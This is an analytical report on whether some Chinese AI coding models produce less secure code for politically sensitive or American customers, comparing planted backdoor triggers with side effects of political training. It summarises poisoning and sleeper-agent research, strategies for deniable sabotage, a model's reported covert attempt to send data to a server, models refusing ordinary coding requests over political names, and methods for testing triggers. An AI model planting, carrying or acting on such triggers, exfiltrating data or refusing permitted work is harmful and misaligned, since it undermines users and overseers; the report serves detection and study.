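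A dispute in October 2026 showed how hard it is to establish intent when a behaviour is rare. The Canadian AI company Cohere found that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a test file to a server in Beijing. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* gives Cohere's estimate that this happened in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, though a service handling 10 million actions a week could still see 100 attempts. Outside researchers suspected that the model had learned the behaviour in training, since Alibaba may have trained it in environments that stored files on Alibaba's cloud. The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* quotes Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang as saying that "it's really hard to assign intention or motivation".

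### Three possible planters

The developer has the most control. It chooses the training data, the order of the training stages and the version it releases, and it can test a trigger before anyone else sees the model. It can also change how the model behaves on its own servers without changing the weights other people download.

It therefore matters where testers ran the models. CrowdStrike ran the published weights of DeepSeek-R1. Booz Allen's report mentions both online services and locally hosted copies, but a company representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models only online. If the representative was right, the results may partly reflect the online services, not just the weights.

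A developer has secretly singled out users by country before, although in ordinary software. Huang reports in *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Claude Code* that Anthropic had put undisclosed code in its coding tool to identify users in China. After a Reddit post exposed the code, an Anthropic employee said it was an experiment to prevent account abuse and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Outsiders could read that code and an employee explained its purpose, but nobody has comparable evidence about the Chinese models.

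A state acting through a developer would have the same technical control as the developer, but it would depend on the company's staff to carry out the order and keep it secret. The Chinese government has considerable leverage over developers. Booz Allen says a regulator must approve every generative AI service available in China, and CrowdStrike says providers must explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. But the rules they cite concern political and illegal content and don't require insecure code. Unlike a single developer, a state could order several companies to plant the same trigger.

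An outsider controls only the text they get into public training data. They can't choose how the developer uses it or test the finished model before its release. Later training may also undo their work. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a round of clean training deactivated a trigger from an earlier stage of fine-tuning.

If an outsider planted the trigger, the developer would be a victim. In a September 2025 Washington Post report, excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike and other experts suggested that coding projects from regions such as Tibet might be of lower quality, or that someone might have tampered with them.

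### How few documents an outsider might need

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) challenged researchers' earlier assumption that an outsider would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, a requirement that would make large models very hard to poison. The paper was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British AI research institute.

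The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 doctored documents to the training data, meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

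The team measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. The text was noticeably worse at an increase of 50, and every model poisoned with 250 or more documents ended training with an increase above 200.

This makes an outside planter more credible, but subtly insecure code is very different from gibberish. In its summary of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as backdoored code, which earlier researchers had found harder to achieve. DeepSeek-R1 has about 50 times as many weights as the largest model in the study. Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any documents into the training data, rather than producing enough of them.

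Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their triggers would survive realistic post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* provides some of that evidence, but poisoned text made up 0.1% of its training data, more than 600 times the share in Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model. Together, the two studies don't show that 250 documents could plant a lasting trigger for insecure code in a commercial model.

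A planted trigger can cause a broad loss of capability, so a general drop in code quality after a sensitive name doesn't rule out sabotage. The invalid PHP in CrowdStrike's Tibetan example could come from a trigger planted by someone who wanted to deny a customer working software. Invalid code would make less sense if the attacker wanted the customer to install the program so that they could break into it.

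A planted trigger can cause either a general collapse or one specific change in behavior. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The model kept writing in English after similar-looking phrases.

### What planting predicts

The predictions depend on what the planter wants. A planter who wants reliability needs the flaw to appear almost every time the target uses the model, while one who wants deniability accepts fewer successes so that the flaws look like ordinary mistakes.

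| Sign | If the planter wants reliability | If the planter wants deniability |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger specificity | Strong effect for the target, almost none for close neighbours | Small effect, perhaps with some spillover to neighbours |
| Stability under paraphrase | Persists across all common descriptions of the target | May vary with the wording and miss some descriptions |
| Consistent classes of flaw | The same few CWE numbers, which the planter knows how to exploit | Common flaws, in roughly the model's usual proportions |
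| Exploitability | Programs work, and attacks on them nearly always succeed | Programs work, but attacks succeed on only some of them |
| Survival through further training | Persists with little loss | May weaken, provided that some effect remains |

Whether a trigger survives also depends on who planted it. A developer's trigger has to survive only the changes customers make after release, because the developer controls all earlier training. An outsider's trigger also has to survive the developer's post-training.

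Both kinds of planter need programs that work. If the extra flaws appeared mainly in programs that don't run, that would be evidence against both, and the remaining suspect would be someone who wanted to disrupt the customer's work.

The deniable version is much harder to test, because an accidental bias could also produce a small, uneven rise in common flaws. Suppose an investigator initially thinks an accident is 20 times as likely as deniable sabotage. If the observed result has a 60% chance under either explanation, the odds remain 20 to 1. A strong and precise effect would be more informative, because an accident would be less likely to produce it. Behavioural tests can therefore provide good evidence for or against a reliable trigger, but may provide very little about a deniable one.

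### Objections from motive and design

CrowdStrike's phrases are a strange choice for a saboteur, because Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan are among the first subjects anyone would test on a Chinese model. CrowdStrike says political biases were to some extent "easy to anticipate". The highest rate in its September figures was for the Islamic State, which is not an obvious target for Chinese espionage. CrowdStrike also tested the names of American security companies, which would be more valuable targets, but its examples of significant increases are Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet.

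The objection is weaker for the later studies, because a US federal agency or defence contractor is a plausible target. Heim also pointed out that coding agents can automatically pick up from a customer's files that the customer is one of these.

The weak effect is another problem for the sabotage theory. Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder is the clearest example because it used matched customers and working attacks. A Russian news article, *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), reports that 70% of the applications for the American defence contractor were vulnerable, compared with 59% for the Chinese one. With 190 applications for each contractor, a gap this large would occur about 2.5% of the time if there were no real difference and Hirundo had made only one comparison.

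Even if the 11-point gap is real, it is a small gain for a saboteur who wants reliability. The model already wrote vulnerable applications for most Chinese defence customers, so an attacker could have relied on its ordinary mistakes. A saboteur loyal to China would presumably want to protect the Chinese contractor. A saboteur who cared mainly about deniability might accept such a small gain, but would still have to think it worth the risk of discovery.

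Refusals make secrecy harder. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, and a customer who gets a refusal can see that the model treats the name differently and take the job to another model. Some models also give reasons for refusing. Booz Allen's appendix quotes written reasoning in which DeepSeek V4-Pro mentions that Falun Gong is banned in China and concludes that it is "better to decline". A company could have trained its model to refuse for legal reasons and separately planted a trigger for insecure code, but the refusals would then draw attention to the names that the saboteur wanted to go unnoticed.

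Large differences between Chinese models are evidence against a single government order covering all of them. All four developers in Booz Allen's study operate under the same laws, yet Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score more than doubled for a US government user, while Kimi K2.5's didn't change. Kimi also refused requests involving Falun Gong and cited Chinese law, so it had evidently learned the political restrictions without writing worse code for the US government user. A government might still have recruited only one company, or a developer might have acted alone. The differences also weaken any innocent explanation that relies only on Chinese law.

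Developers also have a commercial reason not to sabotage their customers. FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a policy brief from a Washington research institute, says that Chinese industrial policy encourages open models partly to build a customer base that depends on Chinese technology. Proof of sabotage would undermine that aim. Suspicion alone has already hurt DeepSeek's business. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove the company's products.

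These objections are strongest against the theories that the government gave an order to the whole industry or that the planter wanted the trigger to work reliably. They matter less if the planter was an outsider, who might not care about a Chinese company's reputation. But the outsider theory needs evidence, such as doctored documents in the training data, and nobody has published any.

### Who claims intent

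The FDD brief comes closest to an accusation, with "may intentionally" in its headline. It argues that the flaws come from the model's biases and not from poor training data, and says CrowdStrike found that the model added them only after it had finished reasoning. CrowdStrike's article describes the model changing course after reasoning only when it refused requests, not when it wrote vulnerable code, so the argument appears to rest on a misreading.

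VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* is equally forceful about the censorship in the model: "DeepSeek knew. It built it. It shipped it." The passage doesn't establish that DeepSeek intended the insecure code.

Others warn of sabotage without claiming that it happened. Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* discusses it as a general threat to AI systems. Booz Allen says that Chinese models give China "a quiet lever" over the work of people who use them, and its appendix refers to "sandbagged code", which suggests that a model held back on purpose. But it also says that the models "did not generate backdoors" and that it has no proof of intent. Senator Tom Cotton told Fox News that the federal government shouldn't buy software from companies that use Chinese coding tools, but he said only that the models introduce more vulnerabilities.

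In September 2025, Meyers and the other experts listed sabotage under government directives as one possible explanation. By November, CrowdStrike considered it unlikely that the model had been deliberately trained to write insecure code. Tom's Hardware quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University as saying that people had worried about politically motivated reductions in code quality "largely without evidence".

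The four Chinese companies in Booz Allen's study didn't respond to Fox News. An editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times, *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI*, says that Western politicians have never provided solid evidence that Chinese models are a security threat, but it doesn't discuss these studies.

Heim gives the clearest independent rejection of the claim that the triggers were planted. He agrees that a developer could train a model to write insecure code in specific situations, but finds it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers intentionally did so with these triggers. He attributes the insecure code to "CCP-aligned fine-tuning", which trains a model to give answers that match the Chinese Communist Party's views.

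## The case that the effect is a side effect of other training

A model can acquire a trigger without anyone planting it. Developers train models to refuse some requests and to treat some subjects carefully, and that training could change the code a model writes for certain customers even if nobody was thinking about code. CrowdStrike leans towards this explanation for DeepSeek-R1, though it says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

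### CrowdStrike's explanation

CrowdStrike suspects that political training gave names such as "Uyghurs" bad associations. When one of these names appears in the system prompt, the model may "behave negatively", which in a coding task means writing insecure code.

There is good evidence that the models have learned something about these names. One sign is that DeepSeek-R1 has refused to write code for Falun Gong. Another is a feature (a pattern of internal activity that researchers can match to a concept) for alignment with the Chinese government, which *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports in versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. To measure the feature's influence, the researchers wrote 30 neutral questions on subjects such as Tibet and Falun Gong. These questions test a model's political answers, not its code.

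CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. It often showed more extreme biases than DeepSeek-R1. Meta built the original Llama, so the bias probably came from DeepSeek-R1's answers. A political attitude that appears in many answers would be expected to spread this way, but so could a planted trigger if the answers included examples of it. CrowdStrike doesn't report results for the same phrases in the original Llama, so some of the bias may have been there already.

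The step from a bad association to insecure code is harder to support. For this, CrowdStrike cites research on emergent misalignment.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a vulnerability. The users never asked for insecure code, and the answers gave no warning about it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trace these examples to the data from the sleeper-agent experiment.

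The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that advised users to electrocute themselves and answers that called for human eradication. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the rate of misaligned answers as about 20%, rising to 65% when the researchers reworded the prompts to evoke a coding context.

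Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. A model trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned. Another model was trained on the original insecure answers, but with the requests changed so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. It also passed the ordinary tests, so the insecure code alone couldn't explain the result. Betley's team suggested that a model must assume bad intentions to make sense of insecure code nobody asked for, but not of insecure code a teacher requested.

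Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, found support for this by calculating how each training example would change some of a model's weights. Identical code often pushed the weights in unrelated or opposite directions, depending on whether the request mentioned an educational purpose.

However, writing insecure code and being broadly hostile are separate behaviours. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the educational examples still write insecure code about as often as models trained on the originals. So insecure code for a Tibetan customer is not evidence that the model has turned hostile.

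In a later paper, Betley's team produced a model that misbehaves only when given a trigger. They trained GPT-4.1 on mostly harmless answers, plus a few that matched Adolf Hitler's biography and all came with the same unusual formatting instruction. The model normally identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved well. With the formatting instruction, it called itself Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the general questions.

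Researchers disagree about why this narrow training has such broad effects. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature, which they call the "toxic persona", that became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Giordani argues instead that the fine-tuning wears away earlier alignment training. He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder and found that the one trained on insecure code gave a harmful sentence about the same probability as the version from before alignment training.

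One of Wang and colleagues' results counts against erosion as the whole explanation. A version of GPT-4o without safety training scored only 7% on their misalignment measure before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, even though it had less safety training to erode.

The two theories suggest different kinds of bad code. A model with a hostile persona might write code intended to harm the customer. A model that had lost some of its later training would write the kind of code common in its original training data, including the usual mistakes.

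### The missing direction

The emergent misalignment experiments trained models on insecure code or bad advice and found bad behaviour in other areas. CrowdStrike's explanation reverses this, with political training as the cause and insecure code as the result, so the experiments don't establish it.

The persona theory gives some reason to expect hostility to lead to insecure code, as well as the reverse. If one feature promotes both hostile answers and insecure code, then anything that activates it might make the model write insecure code, including a name the model associates with something bad. Giordani found a pattern of activity common to insecure code and harmful answers. But when Wang and colleagues strengthened their feature, they measured the effect with 44 written questions, not coding tasks.

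Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct test in *SoK*, a survey of security in AI coding tools that also reports new experiments. They fine-tuned versions of two models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder, on online comments that contained no code, using harmless comments for some versions and toxic ones for others. Each version then wrote solutions to HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python exercises, and the researchers checked the programs with two static analysis tools.

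Training on harmless comments raised the vulnerability rate by 16% and training on toxic comments raised it by 34%, both in relative terms. The programs worked at least as often as before. Longer training increased the rate further, and the increase was larger in Llama, a general-purpose model, than in Qwen, which specialises in code. Training on text unrelated to programming can apparently make a model's code less secure without making it less functional.

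This supports CrowdStrike's explanation only weakly. Short exercises leave little room for serious vulnerabilities, and one of the tools, Pylint, mostly checks general code quality, so many of the problems it flagged may not be exploitable. The comments also weren't political training data. Most importantly, Wu and colleagues didn't vary the customer. If fine-tuning makes code worse for every customer equally, it doesn't change the context effect.

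Political training data also looks quite different from the data in these experiments. A refusal to discuss Tibet, or an answer that repeats the government's position, may be evasive or misleading, but it is not abuse or dangerous advice. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting models were slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on political refusals and propaganda and then measured the security of its code.

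Another reason for caution is that insecure code is evidently a weak cause of misalignment in many open-weight models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight such models on 13 sets of bad examples and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination. On average, the models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to Betley's eight original questions, though the broader tests found some change, including more discrimination. They did not measure whether any of the training made the models write insecure code.

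The models also differed in how much the bad examples affected them. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.001. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, because its results on general skill tests fell by 6.67 percentage points. Qwen's score may be due to its unusual design, since the fine-tuning method reached less of that model than of the others. Even so, similar political training could plausibly affect one company's code and leave another's unchanged.

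### Conditional misalignment

If political training made a model worse in general, its code would be worse for every customer, but CrowdStrike's explanation requires the code to get worse only when certain names appear. Dubiński and colleagues show that bad behaviour can become conditional in this way without anyone choosing the condition.

Three remedies for emergent misalignment worked well on ordinary questions: mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and rewording the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. But the misbehaviour returned when the questions resembled the training data.

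| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers when the prompt resembles the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes (GPT-4o) | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about the sea or fishing |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations (GPT-4o) | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations (GPT-4.1) | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
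| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations (GPT-4o) | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for education (GPT-4.1) | Near 0% | 7.1% |

In the recipe experiment, every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and no other recipe did. The model gave harmless answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. The model did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the misaligned answers.

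For the mixtures with insecure code, the trigger was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The models gave very few misaligned answers to ordinary questions, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. With the Python instruction, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 25% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 43.3% of the time. Some misalignment remained when insecure code was only 5% of the mixture.

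The result for later training on harmless conversations is much weaker. Three trained models each answered eight questions 100 times, so 0.41% is about ten of 2,400 answers. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The educational result also varied by model. GPT-4o, unlike GPT-4.1, showed almost no misalignment when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

The researchers also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This protected the model on ordinary questions, but some harmless instructions, such as one to be truth-seeking, brought the misalignment back. The same instructions did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

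When the team inoculated models against the Hitler persona with an instruction about adopting an unexpected character, the models nearly always claimed to be Hitler with that instruction and almost never without it. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could bring the persona back. All these tests kept the original formatting instruction. The results varied widely between training runs, and one harmless instruction produced the persona 90% of the time in some models and never in others.

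Inoculation caused fewer problems when the models were trained on their own answers or on answers that included reasoning. For GPT-4.1, training on its own answers cut misalignment under the exact training instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training data included reasoning.

Dubiński and colleagues say that conditional misalignment resembles a backdoor "learned incidentally from training data rather than inserted on purpose". This report calls that an incidental trigger. The researchers supplied the bad examples deliberately but didn't intend a Python format or a fishing trip to become a trigger.

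A commercial model learns from a similar mixture. Political examples presumably make up a small part of a large, mostly harmless collection, and a name such as Falun Gong helps distinguish them. The model could learn to behave differently only when the name appears. DeepSeek-V3.1 also became conditionally misaligned in the experiments with mixed data and with later harmless training, so models from this developer aren't immune.

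The experiments show that bad examples can create an accidental trigger, but not that DeepSeek's political examples were bad enough to do so, or that the model's code would get worse as a result. They measured hostile or dangerous answers to general questions, and in the educational test the researchers excluded any answer that contained code.

Betley's team has also studied inductive backdoors, in which a model extends an association from its training data to new kinds of prompt. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) independently analyses one. In most of the backdoored models it examined, a shared set of internal features switched the model between normal and bad behaviour. Those features were only weakly active in the model with the inductive backdoor. Two other features, both specific to Hebrew text and subjects related to Israel, controlled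 its biased behaviour.

An association with one country can therefore distort a model's answers to unrelated questions without switching it into a generally malicious state. This is close to what CrowdStrike proposes for Tibet, although again the test didn't involve code. A detector built to find the common switch could miss such a bias.

### Partial refusal

Political training could also affect code more directly. A model that has learned to refuse requests about a group might write a hasty or incomplete program when it doesn't refuse outright. This explanation doesn't require a hostile persona or bad behaviour spreading from politics to programming.

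The main evidence comes from reasoning traces, the text that some models write before their final answer. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 called Falun Gong "a sensitive group" and wrote that helping might be "against policies". It then turned to the technical task and wrote a detailed plan. In such cases the plan often included snippets of code, but the final answer was a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". Its researchers ran the published weights without outside filters, so the refusals must have come from the model itself.

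When Booz Allen asked MiniMax M2.5 for air-defence software, the model's trace included a rule against helping with military activities, but the model wrote the program anyway. The code tried to load six software libraries that don't exist, and a static analysis tool found more problems in it than in any of MiniMax's other answers to provocative requests.

Sensitive subjects may also interfere with a model's reasoning. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1 can stop reasoning step by step when part of a question is politically sensitive. CrowdStrike found that reasoning models wrote more secure code on average than other models of the same size, so if a mention of Tibet shortened the reasoning, that alone might make the code less secure. However, the observation comes from a discussion of DeepSeek's own app, which CrowdStrike didn't use. Testers could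 check whether the reasoning gets shorter by comparing the length of the traces for sensitive and neutral customers.

### What a reasoning trace can show

Booz Allen describes traces as "the single most direct evidence of training-policy effects on output behavior". The traces do show that the model identified a sensitive subject. A sentence about policy could also affect the code that follows, because a model's later text depends on its earlier text.

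A trace, though, is more text that the model has generated, not a record of its internal computation. Someone who read only DeepSeek-R1's plan for a Falun Gong program would wrongly expect it to comply. The rule that MiniMax M2.5 quoted may be a real part of its training or something it made up. Booz Allen says the model cited its own rule word for word, but only MiniMax could confirm this.

Even an accurate trace wouldn't show that the policy made the code worse. Air-defence software is more specialised than a login page, so a model might invent libraries for it with or without a policy against military work. A fair test would repeat the same task many times for matched customers. Testers could then remove the sentence about policy from some traces and let the model continue. If the programs became more secure, the sentence had contributed to the flaws; otherwise, it may have been only a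 symptom of something else.

Reasoning traces are also only partly available for Qwen3-Coder, where they would be most useful because it had by far the largest increase in Booz Allen's study.

The published excerpts fit partial refusal slightly better than emergent misalignment. After Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for insecure code, its traces sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. The excerpts from DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax M2.5 contain caution and rules, with no sign of malice. But the companies chose which excerpts to publish, and no excerpt was published with a matched comparison of the code.

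### What the explanation predicts

The two routes from political training to insecure code lead to somewhat different predictions.

| Sign | If a bad association spreads to code | If the model partly refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger specificity | Strongest for names the training treats as bad, with some spillover to related names | Strongest for names that also cause refusals |
| Stability under paraphrase | Persists across descriptions of the same group, though unrelated wording may also set it off | Persists, but varies with the language of the prompt if refusals do |
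| Consistent classes of flaw | Common flaws, in roughly the model's usual proportions | Mostly omissions, such as missing login checks |
| Exploitability | Programs work as often as before but contain more flaws | More programs are incomplete or don't run |
| Survival through further training | Fades in general, but may remain in contexts that resemble the political training | Weakens when training removes the refusals |

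If the effect is a side effect of other training, it should depend on how politically sensitive the trigger is, not on the value of the target. The high rate for the Islamic State in CrowdStrike's earlier figures fits this well. Western developers also train their models to treat that group as dangerous, so Western models should write worse code for it too. CrowdStrike could check this, because it sent the same prompts to every model it tested.

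The results for American customers fit this explanation less well. A US federal agency is not a banned subject in China, and a rule against military work wouldn't explain why Qwen3-Coder wrote weaker code for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one. Political training might portray the US government as an adversary, but that is an extra assumption with little evidence.

Comparing English and Chinese prompts would also test this explanation. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* reports that six of eight models that answered political questions factually in English refused or steered the answer in Chinese. GLM-Z1, one of the six, answered all 32 questions in English but refused to discuss subjects such as Tiananmen and Hong Kong in Chinese. If partial refusal causes the insecure code, models like this should write less secure code when the prompt is in Chinese. Booz Allen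 ran its tests in both languages and could publish the comparison.

Kimi K2.5 had learned the political restrictions but wrote no worse code for the US government, which is evidence against the simplest version of the theory. Kimi may be less susceptible to the effect, since Domingues and colleagues found large differences between models. But unless someone measures Kimi's susceptibility separately, almost any result could be explained this way.

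Many of these predictions also fit a planter who wants deniability. The explanations differ more clearly on whether the effect depends on the political training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes a way to measure the strength of an accidental trigger that testers could adapt to this question. They would measure the context effect before and after the training and subtract:

*change due to training = E(c) after training − E(c) before training*

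Suppose mentioning a Tibetan bank instead of a Danish one raises the rate of vulnerable code by two percentage points before political training and by seven afterwards. The training stage then accounts for five of those seven points. Training another copy of the model on the same amount of non-political text would show whether the political content mattered. Wu and colleagues' result for harmless comments shows why this control is necessary.

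Outsiders rarely have access to a model from just before its political training, but they can test one whose censorship was removed later. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes edited versions of DeepSeek-R1 that answer political questions without refusing and keep most of their general ability. If the context effect disappeared in these versions, that would support the side-effect explanation, and if it stayed the same, political refusals would be a less likely cause. But a saboteur could have hidden examples of insecure code in the political training data, and removing the censorship might then also remove the planted trigger.

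## Which wordings set the behaviour off

Anyone who can run a model can reword its prompt, though outsiders can rarely retrain it. Rewording the prompt tests two of the five signs together. Trigger specificity is whether the insecure code appears only for a particular customer, and stability under paraphrase is whether it appears no matter how the prompt describes that customer.

### Why the two signs pull apart

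A trigger can depend on a fixed string of characters or on a meaning. If the trigger is the string "Tibet", the model writes worse code for a company "based in Tibet" but its usual code for one "based in Lhasa", the region's capital. It is easy to tell which prompts contain the string, but a paraphrase that leaves it out won't set off the behaviour. If the trigger is the idea of Tibet, both companies get worse code, and so might a Tibetan charity in India. This kind of trigger still works when the prompt is paraphrased, but it is harder to work out which prompts set it off.

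Ordinary training can also tie a model's behaviour to a meaning rather than to exact words. A model that has learned to treat Tibet as a delicate subject will probably react to it under several descriptions. An effect that survives paraphrase could therefore be the work of a competent saboteur or a side effect of political training. If the effect disappears when the prompt is paraphrased, it could still be planted, because a planted string and an accidental quirk about one word would both behave that way.

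The pattern that most suggests a planted trigger is a strong effect that appears for every description of one customer but not for similar customers. Learned associations tend to spread to related subjects, so a model that writes worse code when a prompt mentions Tibet would probably also write slightly worse code when it mentions Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region. But an accidental trigger can be just as narrow if the training that caused it singled out one group. The Chinese government bans Falun Gong but not every group that teaches meditation, so political training could teach a model to treat that name differently from the names of similar groups.

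A trigger may also need two conditions at once. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* introduces a version of Qwen2.5 with a planted political slant that appears only when the user claims to work for the federal government and also asks for a position on policy. Testers who tried each condition separately would not find it. A similar trigger for code might need a particular customer and a particular kind of program, so testers have to vary both.

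### Choosing the phrases

For each task, the testers change only the description of the customer. Suppose the suspect phrase is "a bank in Ruritania". They would compare it with five other kinds of phrase:

- Paraphrases, such as "a Ruritanian lender" or "a bank in Strelsau", which gives the capital and leaves out the country's name.
- Translations of the whole prompt, for example into French or Chinese.
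- Near neighbours, such as "a bank in Graustark" (the country next door) or "a bakery in Ruritania".
- Equally sensitive phrases from other countries, meaning customers who are just as controversial, but in a dispute that doesn't concern the suspected planter.
- Neutral phrases, such as "a bank in Denmark".

When testers translate a wording, they should also translate the neutral phrase and calculate the context effect within each language, because a model may write weaker code for everyone when the prompt is in French.

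Equally sensitive phrases unrelated to China can help show whether the model reacts to political controversy in general or only to subjects sensitive in China. For example, a prompt that mentions Tibet might be compared with one that says the customer is a Kurdish or Catalan organisation. If those customers got equally bad code, the model would be reacting to political conflict of any kind, which is hard to reconcile with a saboteur working for China. If only subjects sensitive in China made the code worse, political training and sabotage would both remain possible explanations.

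Names with two meanings offer another way to check whether a trigger depends on the string or its meaning. "Georgia" is both a country and an American state. A trigger on the string would affect code for a bank in Georgia whether the prompt placed it near Tbilisi or Atlanta, while a trigger on the meaning would affect only one of the two.

The testers need several phrases of each kind, because small changes in wording can alter the code for reasons unrelated to the customer. If ten neutral phrases produced vulnerable code at rates between 17% and 24%, a suspect phrase at 26% would barely stand out, even with enough answers to rule out sampling error. The testers should also choose all the phrases before seeing any results, so that they can't keep inventing phrases close to the suspect one until one happens to give a low rate.

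### A switch, a gradient and a flat decline

The table gives invented rates of vulnerable code for a model that originally produced it 20% of the time for everyone.

| Phrase | Switch on a string | Switch on a meaning | Gradient | Flat decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a bank in Ruritania" | 60% | 60% | 32% | 35% |
| "a bank in Strelsau" | 20% | 57% | 30% | 34% |
| The suspect prompt in French | 22% | 56% | 29% | 35% |
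| "a bank in Graustark" | 21% | 22% | 27% | 35% |
| An equally sensitive customer elsewhere | 20% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| "a bank in Denmark" | 20% | 20% | 20% | 34% |

Two ratios summarise the differences. Each divides one context effect by another, using the Danish bank as the neutral phrase throughout:

*retention = E(paraphrase) / E(suspect phrase)*

*spillover = E(near neighbour) / E(suspect phrase)*

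For the switch on a string, the suspect phrase has an effect of 40 points, retention is 0% (0 / 40) and spillover is about 3% (1 / 40). For the switch on a meaning, retention is about 93% (37 / 40) and spillover is 5%. For the gradient, retention is 83% (10 / 12) and spillover is 58% (7 / 12). The neighbouring country clearly distinguishes the switch on a meaning from the gradient, which paraphrases alone would hardly do.

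In the flat decline, the context effect is only one point and the ratios are meaningless. The model has become worse for everybody, which is diffuse capability loss. The testers would notice it only by comparing the model with an earlier version or another model of similar ability.

Testers need few answers to detect a switch. About 20 independent answers for each phrase give them an 80% chance of distinguishing 60% from 20% at the usual 5% threshold. For the same chance and threshold, they need about 1,300 answers for each phrase to distinguish the Ruritanian bank (32%) from its neighbour in the gradient (27%).

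When effects are small, testers can also easily conclude that one phrase is a specific trigger when they only lack evidence that similar phrases work too. Suppose they collect 250 answers per phrase and find vulnerable code in 20% of answers for Denmark, 25% for Graustark and 28% for Ruritania. The increase over Denmark is statistically significant for Ruritania (*p* is about 0.04) but not for Graustark (*p* is about 0.18). These results don't show that the effect is specific to Ruritania, because a direct comparison of Ruritania with Graustark gives a *p* of about 0.45.

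A large jump in weaknesses alone doesn't show that a trigger was planted, either. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) found weaknesses in 77–92% of programs from ten open-weight models when the surrounding code contained insecure instructions, compared with 2–5% on a separate set of ordinary tasks.

### Triggers that nobody planted

The most detailed evidence on accidental triggers in code models comes from Chen and colleagues, who call them natural backdoors. They examined 44 scenarios, each combining a model, a wrong output and one of four tasks: detecting defects, searching for code, summarising it or repairing it. For each scenario, they used software to search for a variable or function name that would push the model towards the wrong output. The models had standard training on clean data, so any trigger found was accidental.

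The table shows how often the triggers worked, averaged over the wrong outputs for each task.

| Model | Task | Average success of incidental triggers |
|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | Defect detection | 68% |
| CodeBERT | Defect detection | 38% |
| CodeT5 | Defect detection | 6% |
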